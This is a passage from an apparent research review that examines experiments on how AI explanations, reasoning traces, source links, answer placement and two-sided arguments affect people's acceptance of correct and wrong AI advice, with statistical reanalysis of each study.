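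Discrimination was negative because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This resulted from how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted facts that most people would not know, so they tried 32 questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. Each question had two options, so most people favoured the wrong answer before any AI was involved.

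The break-even accuracy here is $4.6/(11.0+4.6) \approx 0.29$, so explanations would improve decisions with any system that is right more than 29% of the time. This figure probably makes explanations look better than they would on ordinary questions, because participants already accepted 78% of the wrong short answers. That left little room for that share to rise, and much more room for acceptance of correct answers to rise. The reverse would be true on questions where people lean towards the truth. If they already accepted 90% of correct short answers, an explanation could add at most 10 points, while acceptance of wrong answers could rise much further.

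Even with these favourable questions, people caught fewer errors when they saw explanations. If the rates held for a system that was right 90% of the time, adding explanations would raise the combined accuracy of the person and AI from 63% to 72%, but people would catch 17 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 22.

Explanations also left people more satisfied. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and explanations raised the average from 2.6 to 5.5 for correct answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. Participants could then write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied. For correct answers without sources, adding an explanation reduced the share who wanted to ask something from 71.4% to 28.2%. For wrong answers, the share fell almost as much, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

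Readers who have no more questions lose a chance to discover a mistake, though asking more questions may not have helped much. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and then had them try the same questions again with follow-up prompts. Only three of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right, but in two of those cases ChatGPT itself had given the right answer the second time.

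The explanations had no significant effect on how long people took. When the answer was correct and had no sources, people spent 1.08 minutes on the question with a paragraph of explanation and 1.05 minutes without one. Either many people skimmed the paragraph, or reading it replaced time they would have spent thinking about the question, and neither suggests much careful checking.

The design may have exaggerated the effect because everyone saw responses both with and without explanations, which could make a missing explanation look suspicious. In fact, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. People who only see short answers may not find the lack of an explanation suspicious.

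### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources were more useful than explanations because they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mainly made people more likely to agree, as the table shows. When there was no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Kim and colleagues found that these two effects differed significantly (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% back up to 76.9%.

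The links let people check the answer. They led to real and relevant pages that tended to be accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected answers that conflicted with the sources. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect who they were or how much they already doubted the answer. A system that supplied poor or invented sources would not offer the same protection.

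Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers enough information to spot the error. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002). When wrong answers had no explanation, agreement averaged 73.2% across the conditions with and without sources.

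Contradictions therefore brought agreement back to roughly the level seen with no explanation. This partly supports the verifiability account, since people caught more errors when the text made them possible to spot. But about seven in ten still agreed with the answer despite the contradictory explanation. This comparison is weaker than the others in the experiment because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation, so it is unclear how often people would have rejected a correct answer because of an error in its explanation.

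### When more acceptance leads to better decisions

If explanations mainly make people readier to agree, their effect on accuracy should depend on whether the AI is better at the task than the person. The longer formula for team accuracy makes this precise. Suppose an explanation makes people switch to the AI's answer more often when it contradicts their own, by the same amount $\delta$ whether the AI is right or wrong. Both $H$ and $F$ in the formula rise by $\delta$, so accuracy changes by

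$$(1-p_H)\,p\,\delta - p_H(1-p)\,\delta = (p-p_H)\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the AI's accuracy and $p_H$ is the person's accuracy without help. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person is right 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 10 points, accuracy rises by only 1.5 points. If the two are equally accurate, the gain is zero, and if the person is better, it becomes a loss.

This helps explain an influential early result from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI was more accurate than both the person and the best team, so they ran studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely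 to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to predict whether job applicants had been hired. They designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people for the first 20 applicants and less accurate for the next 20. For the first 20, both the participant and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also had a rating of personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the outcome. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked this rating.

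Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw one or three lines of reasoning that led to the recommendation, edited from the model's reasoning trace.

| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
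| Gain in accuracy from first half to second | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Participants in all three groups relied less on the AI once they had information it lacked. But in the second half, people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often than people who saw none, by about four percentage points (p < 0.001 for both brief and extensive reasoning). Their accuracy also improved less between the two halves (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and p = 0.002 for extensive reasoning). Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning leads people to use their own knowledge less.

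The agreement figures support this conclusion better than the accuracy figures do. The accuracy gain is the second-half score minus the first-half score, so it shrinks if people do worse in the second half or better in the first. Chen and colleagues say that showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so some of the difference between 18.2% and 15.0% could come from higher first-half scores.

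Explanations slightly improved decisions in a study of used-car prices where the AI was more accurate than its users. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each of 16 cars and was right on 12 of them. Half the participants also saw an explanation of one or two sentences. Across the conditions, explanations raised the share of correct decisions from about 62.5% to 65.4%, which just met the study's one-sided test (p = 0.025). Every group still did worse than the 75% the AI would have scored alone. Participants overrode the AI when it was right in 20.8% of all trials, and when it was wrong in 9.7% of all trials.

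Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that adding explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's predictions but no more accurate. They gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions of either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone in census data earned more than a set amount. The predictions were right for about two thirds of the students and about three quarters of the census cases. Some participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or one that GPT-4o had written in a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". Each combination of dataset and format had 40 participants. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after every case whether they had been right.

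People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats (p = 0.44), nor did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. These results do not prove that the explanations damaged people's judgement, because an experiment of this size would easily miss a small gain in accuracy. For example, if the AI were ten percentage points more accurate than its users and explanations raised the rate of switching to its answer by ten points, accuracy would rise by only one point.

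More persuasive or longer explanations did not increase acceptance further. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, persuasive explanations had a smaller and only marginal effect on reliance, and reliance tapered off with the propaganda style, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. These participants also took much longer to decide. Chen and colleagues found no difference in agreement between one line of reasoning and three. Both results suggest that having some explanation matters more than how much is given, as expected if people treat it as a cue.

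In the wider literature, explanations also show little average benefit for accuracy. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This second result concerns people and AI in general, so it cannot show what explanations contribute. An average near zero for explanations would fit the formula if some studies used an AI that was better than its users and others used one that was no better, but it would also result if explanations had no effect at all.

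### Do explanations increase over-reliance?

A common summary of this research is that explanations increase over-reliance. The experiments provide stronger evidence that explanations increase acceptance in general.

| Study | Change in acceptance of correct advice | Change in acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Rise | Rise |
| Kim and colleagues, no sources | +11.0 points (p = 0.002) | +4.6 points, with no separate test |
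| Kim and colleagues, with sources | +6.5 points, with no separate test | +8.7 points, with no separate test |
| Mishra and colleagues | +4.7 points (p = 0.007) | +2.3 points (p = 0.515) |
| Marusich and colleagues | Overall rise only | Rise in an exploratory plot, with no separate test |
| Chen and colleagues | Overall rise only | Overall rise only |

Kim and colleagues come closest to showing that explanations reliably increase agreement with wrong answers. Without sources, explanations raised agreement by 4.6 points, from 241 to 255 people out of 308. A simple calculation gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 11 points, so this comparison alone leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. But agreement also rose when sources were present, and combining the two comparisons gives a rise of nearly 7 points, with an interval of about 2 to 11. The explanations therefore probably did increase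 over-reliance, although the calculation is approximate because it treats every response as independent, and the result applies to questions that most people get wrong unaided.

Bansal and colleagues also concluded that acceptance rose whether or not the AI was correct, using an AI about as accurate as people. In the plot by Marusich and colleagues, acceptance in the groups with explanations also seemed to rise at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, which would mean that people became worse at telling them apart. However, the researchers added this analysis after seeing the main results and did not test it.

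In the used-car study, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them. This difference could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence that explanations are safe, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts and the 95% interval for the rate with explanations runs from about 32% to 44%. The effect of explanations on acceptance also didn't differ significantly between right and wrong advice. Discrimination rose from 0.27 to 0.35, which could easily be chance too. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people accept good advice selectively, even though the change in acceptance was significant for right advice and not for wrong advice.

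In the same experiment, a different addition to the display did reliably increase acceptance of wrong advice. Half the participants saw two extra verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on photographs of the car and the other only on its specifications. They overrode 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for participants who didn't see the extra verdicts (p = 0.040). The difference came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, where showing them lowered the share from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no reason for extra confidence. Participants seem to have taken it as confirmation anyway, even though both verdicts came from the same model.

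Whether higher acceptance counts as over-reliance also depends on the definition. Schoeffer and colleagues compare a person's overall acceptance rate with the AI's accuracy. By this definition, explanations without sources made over-reliance worse in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where they raised acceptance from about 73% to 81% for a system that was right half the time. In the used-car study, explanations raised acceptance from about 67% to 72% for a system that was right 75% of the time. People there had relied on the AI too little by the same definition, and explanations brought their acceptance rate closer to its accuracy. Yet in both studies people caught fewer of the AI's errors when they had explanations, though only slightly fewer in the used-car study.

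The summary is also too broad, because some explanations reduce over-reliance, as the highlighted paths did in the hardest mazes. None of the written explanations in this section had a comparable effect. Even when the explanations contradicted themselves, people agreed with wrong answers only slightly less often than the average for answers without an explanation.

Researchers would need much larger experiments to settle the question for ordinary written explanations, particularly when the effect is as small as in the used-car study. They would need about 7,000 independent judgements of wrong advice in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60.0% to 62.3%. Mishra and colleagues had 480. For the same chance of detecting the rise from 78.2% to 82.8% that Kim and colleagues observed without sources, researchers would need about 1,160, nearly four times as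 many as Kim and colleagues had.

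## Experiments on whether the answer or the reasoning comes first

Comparing advice with and without an explanation doesn't show whether it matters which part people read first. A short literature search found no experiment that tested this by showing people identical text and moving only the answer. Researchers have instead hidden the answer behind a button, delayed the reasons or left the answer out. These changes affect more than the order, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of order.

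### Full traces, summaries and answers alone

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 US adults to solve ten LSAT-style reasoning questions with help from a chatbot. Participants had to message the chatbot at least once per question. One group saw only the model's final answer. Another saw the model's full reasoning trace, followed by an optional "Final Answer" button. A third saw a short summary of the reasoning and then the answer, in a single message. The researchers used two models and chose the questions so that each model answered five of the ten correctly.

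| | Answer only | Full trace, answer behind a button | Summary, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Questions right, out of ten | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw the full trace did worse than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both), although Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that traces would help. This result cannot be attributed to the order of the reasoning and the answer, because the groups differed in other ways. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a different model for the full traces. They chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but one model's arguments for its wrong answers may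 still have been more persuasive than the other's. The traces were also much longer than the summaries, and reaching the answer took an extra click.

Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, since it let people form their own view before seeing the model's conclusion. If so, the experiment if anything understates the harm done by full traces. That may be right, but the button could also have lowered scores if some people misread a long trace and answered without checking the conclusion.

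The experiment also had no answer-first group. Both groups that saw reasoning saw it before the answer, so even if they had used the same model, comparing them would have tested the effects of length and the button.

The summary and answer-only groups make a cleaner comparison because they used the same model. The summary group scored only 0.07 questions lower (p = 0.64), with a rough 95% interval from 0.37 lower to 0.23 higher. The summary did raise trust (p = 0.011). People who saw reasoning also had to rate it after every question, which may have made them read it more carefully. The ratings probably also help explain why sessions averaged 59 minutes in the summary group and 43 in the answer-only group.

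The main results do not give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and these rates cannot be worked out from scores alone. For example, if people who reject a wrong answer find the right one half the time, the full-trace group could have reached its score by accepting either 95% of correct answers and 72% of wrong ones, or 80% of correct answers and 42% of wrong ones. The similar scores of the other two groups are ambiguous for the same reason.

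People who read full traces overestimated their scores by more than the other two groups did, almost entirely because they scored lower. All three groups thought they had got about eight questions right.

When participants described how they had used the chatbot, 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group said it was their main source of answers, a difference that could be due to chance. About 10% of the full-trace group complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

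Fernandes and colleagues take their results as evidence against the effort account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes. They read that account as predicting that long, effortful explanations reduce over-reliance. But it predicts a reduction only when an explanation makes the advice easier to check, which a long trace may not do. Overestimating one's score is also different from accepting wrong advice.

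In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, reasoning that appeared word by word before the recommendation still raised agreement with the AI. The experiment had no answer-first group, so we can't tell whether agreement would have risen more if the recommendation had come first.

### Delaying or hiding the reasons

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, varied when people saw the reasons for an answer. They recruited 68 people online and gave each six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. An AI answered yes or no and gave a rationale of a few sentences. Depending on the group, the rationale appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button.

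People accepted 89% of the answers when the rationale appeared immediately, 95% when it was delayed and 88% when they had to ask for it. The differences in acceptance, trust and confidence were not statistically significant, but with only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. If the groups were equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the difference in acceptance between the delayed and immediate formats runs from −2 to 14 percentage points. No group saw the rationale before the answer, so the experiment tested the effects of delaying the rationale and making people ask for it, rather than the effect of order.

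Sun and colleagues also varied whether the rationale was sound or flawed, and they ended some rationales with a sentence expressing certainty or hesitation. Every participant saw both sound and flawed rationales, and comparing the same person's responses to both makes effects easier to detect.

| What the rationale was like | Answers accepted | Trust in the information, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
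| Sound | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 |
| Ended with certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No statement of certainty | 91% | 3.97 |
| Ended with hesitation | 84% | 3.75 |

Both the soundness of the rationale and the statement of certainty significantly affected acceptance. People followed the statement of certainty even though it appeared equally often with sound and flawed rationales and so was no guide to their quality.

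A flawed rationale could come with a correct answer. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the flawed rationale starts by placing Miami in California but correctly concludes that the city is not on the West Coast. If the other answers were also correct, the fall from 94% to 86% would mean that people reject some correct answers when they notice a mistake in the reasoning. The experiment by Kim and colleagues could not show this kind of under-reliance.

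Two other experiments varied the order or timing of explanations, but neither varied whether the AI's verdict came before or after its reasons. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people judged whether claims were true with the help of two explanations, one above the other. Which type of explanation came first did not significantly affect whether people changed their minds, and neither did whether the accurate one came first. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), with 628 participants, compared explanations given before people made a decision with explanations given after an initial decision.

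### Withholding the answer

If people accept bad advice because they anchor on a verdict they see early, removing the verdict should reduce over-reliance, probably by more than moving it to the end would. Bo and colleagues tested removing it, along with two other ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o.

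Bo and colleagues compared four versions of AI advice. The ordinary version recommended an answer and explained it. The second was the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. The third highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and told participants that these words were uncertain. The fourth gave the reasoning but withheld the final answer.

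The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their own first answer. For the jars, advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the person's estimate, and any move towards the advice counts as following it.

| | Followed correct LSAT advice | Followed wrong LSAT advice | Moved towards helpful jar advice | Moved towards harmful jar advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
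| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the LSAT questions, withholding the answer lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 19 percentage points (p = 0.002). Acceptance of correct advice fell by 8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Discrimination, or how well people told correct advice from wrong advice, rose from about 0.26 to 0.53 on the $d'$ scale, calculated from the acceptance rates. Bo and colleagues instead divided the acceptance rate for helpful advice by the rate for harmful advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.54, which was not significant (p = 0.09).

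The results for the jars were less encouraging. Withholding the answer made people less likely to move towards both helpful advice (p < 0.001) and harmful advice (p = 0.004), and discrimination between the two hardly changed. When following advice is defined as moving more than halfway towards it, people given the ordinary advice followed 80% of helpful advice and 61% of harmful advice. With the answer withheld, people followed 45% of each, so by this measure they did not tell the two apart. The paper lists the fall from 80% to 45% as non-significant, which is hard to reconcile with its size.

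The results may have differed between the tasks because people had to do the last calculation themselves to use the jar advice. Bo and colleagues suggest that many didn't think it was worth the effort, particularly if they were happy with their own estimate. Some final estimates also fell outside the range between the person's first estimate and the advice, so a few people may have tried the calculation and got it wrong.

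People spent longer on advice when the answer was withheld. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they spent on their first attempt. On the jar task, this ratio was nearly twice as high with the answer withheld as with ordinary advice. Highlighting also slowed people down, while the disclaimer made little difference.

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of helpful to harmful advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62 on the LSAT questions (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because Bo and colleagues ran many comparisons without adjusting for their number, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve this ratio on the jar task. They warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears every time. None of the three changes significantly affected the accuracy of final answers on either task.

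The most useful figure on order is the 19-point fall in acceptance of wrong LSAT advice when the AI gave an argument without an answer. Moving the answer to the end would probably have a smaller effect, since people would still see it. But the figure is only a rough guide, because the argument in the version without an answer was newly written and may have been less convincing. All participants had also committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which may have reduced the influence of the AI's answer.

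### Reasons without a recommendation

If people can take the AI's answer, they may never work through the reasons. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) looked for this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by testing whether people learned anything from the AI's explanations. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each nutrition fact, such as avocados being high in fat, was relevant to three questions. Participants answered the first question alone, the second with help from a simulated AI and the third alone.

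Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments. In one, participants saw a recommendation with an explanation; in another, they chose a meal first and then saw both; and in the other, they saw only the explanation. In every experiment, the same participants also answered some sets of questions without AI help. The scores below show how much people improved on the first question. A score of 1 means they corrected every earlier mistake, and 0 means they did not improve.

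| Form of help | Improvement while helped | Same stage without AI | Improvement afterwards | Same stage without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own choice first, then both (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help led to better choices at the time. Only the explanation on its own led to significantly more learning than no help (p = 0.0007), and Gajos and Mamykina found the same in a second sample of 270 people. The most likely reason is that people had to think about the explanation to use it. When the AI also recommended a meal, they could take the recommendation and ignore the explanation.

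This is some of the better evidence that seeing the AI's answer discourages people from working through the reasons. It doesn't show that putting the answer last would help, since a reader can skip to the end of a short response. Separate experiments tested the three forms of help, so the comparison between them is indirect. The display also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal in the other conditions.

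The AI in these experiments was always right, although participants had been told that it sometimes made mistakes, so the experiments did not measure over-reliance. A wrong explanation without a recommendation could mislead people just as effectively, and the LSAT results suggest that people would still follow a good deal of bad advice in this form.

The nutrition task also made it easy to get from the explanation to the answer. Someone who had just read that avocados are high in fat only had to find the meal with avocado in it, whereas the people estimating beans had to do arithmetic. Withholding the answer may therefore work best when readers can easily work it out from the reasons. Even with the easy nutrition questions, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking learned more from the explanations than people who didn't (0.39 against 0.26, p = 0.02).

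### An experiment that would isolate the order

A direct test could use advice like the faulty explanation of the coat price. The sentence "The answer is B" would appear above the reasoning for some people and below it for others. The rest of the text would be identical, so it could not contain phrases such as "to see why" that make sense in only one order. The whole response would appear at once, with no button or delay.

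Participants would need to see both correct and wrong advice, and some of the wrong explanations should contain an error that a careful reader could find. It would be better to show the question and the advice together, so that nobody commits to an answer before seeing the advice. A separate group could answer the questions without help, so that researchers could estimate how often people switched to the AI's answer, using Berger and colleagues' method for experiments with no initial answers.

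This design would show whether order matters in ordinary use, where people are free to skip. To find out why, the researchers could add two groups who see the same responses one sentence at a time and cannot move on until they have seen everything. Any difference between these two groups could be due to anchoring but not to people stopping early.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 65%, the researchers would need about 1,470 independent judgements for each order. Several judgements from one person are not independent, since some people are more trusting than others. Suppose each participant judged eight pieces of wrong advice and the correlation between any two of their judgements was 0.1. The number of judgements required would then rise by a factor of

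$$1 + (8-1)\times 0.1 = 1.7,$$

to about 2,500, which means around 313 people for each order. A ten-point difference would need only about a quarter as many.

These figures are for wrong advice alone. To show that the order helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice, the researchers would have to compare the changes in reliance on the two. That would take roughly twice as many participants if the order affected reliance only on wrong advice, and more if it affected reliance on both.

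## Experiments on what the explanation says

An explanation can be a sentence supporting the answer, pages of working that the model generated before answering, or a case for and against. Most of the experiments described so far used short texts supporting the answer, and people who saw them became more willing to accept it. Other researchers have varied how many sides the explanation presents, how long it is, how certain it sounds and whether it contains mistakes. Many of these changes only make people more or less willing to agree, but a few seem to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

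### One side, both sides or the full trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared five versions of AI advice on maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problems themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates. They assigned 25 people to each version. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and said whether each was correct. Participants earned 25 cents for every right judgement, plus a $3 base payment.

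All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that lets users see its full reasoning trace. One group saw only the answer, another also saw the trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups saw text that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. One of these groups got an argument that R1's answer was correct, and the other got a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

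| What participants saw | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | Discrimination, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace, then answer | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full trace, then answer | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

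The last column follows from the acceptance rates. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell the difference. The one-sided argument fits this description, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The trace does not fit, because it raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw traces therefore told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people who saw both sides. Palod and colleagues also describe the two-sided explanation as the only version that raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, compared with the answer alone, but the summary did both too, by smaller amounts.

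None of these differences is firmly established, because each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements and the difference between any two has a standard error of around 7 points. Compared with the answer alone, the changes in acceptance of wrong answers range from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 3.8. Chance could easily produce changes of that size, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of the four explanations changed over-reliance. Acceptance of right answers rose by 14 or 15 points with a trace or a one-sided argument. Those rises are about twice their standard error, but the paper does not test them.

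Palod and colleagues compared the other versions only with the two-sided explanation. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted significantly more wrong answers than people who saw both sides (p = 0.017), and people who saw only the answer made significantly fewer correct judgements (p = 0.032). These p-values come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between questions. The paper also gives simple intervals for the same comparisons, which include zero. For example, the two-sided group judged 7.3 points more answers correctly than the answer-only group, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. It is unclear why the model gives narrower intervals, since allowing for repeated judgements by the same person normally widens them. The paper reports 15 such tests, so two results near the significance threshold are weak evidence.

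The paper's main measure, which it calls false trust, can also make an explanation look safer than it is. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-p)\,a_w}{p\,a_c+(1-p)\,a_w}.$$

The one-sided argument lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9%, even though it led people to accept more wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers rose proportionally more, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those accepted. A reviewer can therefore score better on false trust while catching fewer errors. All four explanations lowered false trust compared with the answer alone.

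In the table, reviewers accept both right and wrong answers about 7 points less often with the two-sided explanation than with the trace. If these rates were exact and the system were right on 900 items out of 1,000, switching from the trace to the two-sided explanation would lead reviewers to reject about 66 more correct answers and catch about 7 more errors. The switch would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

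The versions also differed in layout. The trace and the summary appeared above the answer, making them reasoning-first responses, while the arguments appeared below it. The trace group may have done well because of what the trace contained or because they read it before the answer. The answers did all come from one model, unlike in the LSAT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues.

Participants' ratings suggest that traces helped mainly by making some readers less willing to accept the AI's answers. After judging each answer, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, but about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones when they found it unhelpful (calculated from the paper's figures). A confused or meandering trace may be a sign of a problem that a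 polished argument would hide. However, people rated the explanation after deciding whether to accept the answer, so they may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

The one-sided argument helped little when people said they could not solve a problem. They judged 51.2% of answers correctly with it, close to chance, compared with 46.7% with only the answer, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 58.9% with the trace. The verifiability account predicts this for an argument that readers cannot check, though these subgroups are small and the paper does not test the differences.

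How a two-sided explanation works depends on the content of the case against the answer. In the example Palod and colleagues print, R1 had answered a calculus question correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but identified none in the working. Like a disclaimer, such text can make readers more cautious without giving them any evidence about the particular answer. A case against a wrong answer would be far more useful if it named the error, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

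### Arguments for both verdicts

An earlier study showed people both arguments without the AI's verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers.

One group had no help. A second read ten passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third read a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict. ChatGPT based its explanation on the retrieved passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. A fourth group read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw both the passages and the single explanation.

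| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

The claims had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when ChatGPT was wrong gave the same answer as ChatGPT. People who read the single explanation agreed with 65% of wrong verdicts. People who read both arguments never saw the verdict, and their answers matched it 44% of the time when it was wrong, a significant improvement (p = 0.009). But when ChatGPT was right, they were significantly less accurate than people who read the single explanation (73% compared with 87%, p = 0.008).

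The $d'$ calculated from these agreement rates was almost identical with one argument and with two, so giving both sides seems to have made people less likely to follow ChatGPT without making them better at telling when it was right. People would make more correct decisions with the single explanation if the system were right more than $21/(14+21) = 60\%$ of the time. At ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%, the rates imply that people were right about 69% of the time with both arguments and 74% with the single explanation.

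These results also reflect two changes at once, because the group shown both arguments saw an opposing case and did not see the AI's answer. Over-reliance fell by 21 points, close to the 19-point fall that Bo and colleagues found on LSAT questions when they withheld the answer but kept a one-sided argument. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing the answer. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, which kept the answer visible, people who saw both sides accepted wrong answers 11 points less often than people who saw one.

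Having two arguments doesn't help if the reader has no way to choose between them. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated that he ranked third, and its opposing argument correctly put him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia. Someone who doesn't follow baseball has to pick the argument that sounds more convincing, and about 42% of the reasons people gave for their decisions were based on which side seemed stronger.

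Another 27% of the reasons relied on a different clue. ChatGPT sometimes could not argue for the wrong side and conceded the point in both arguments. This weakness helped people in 2023, but a stronger model that could argue well for either verdict would give readers fewer clues.

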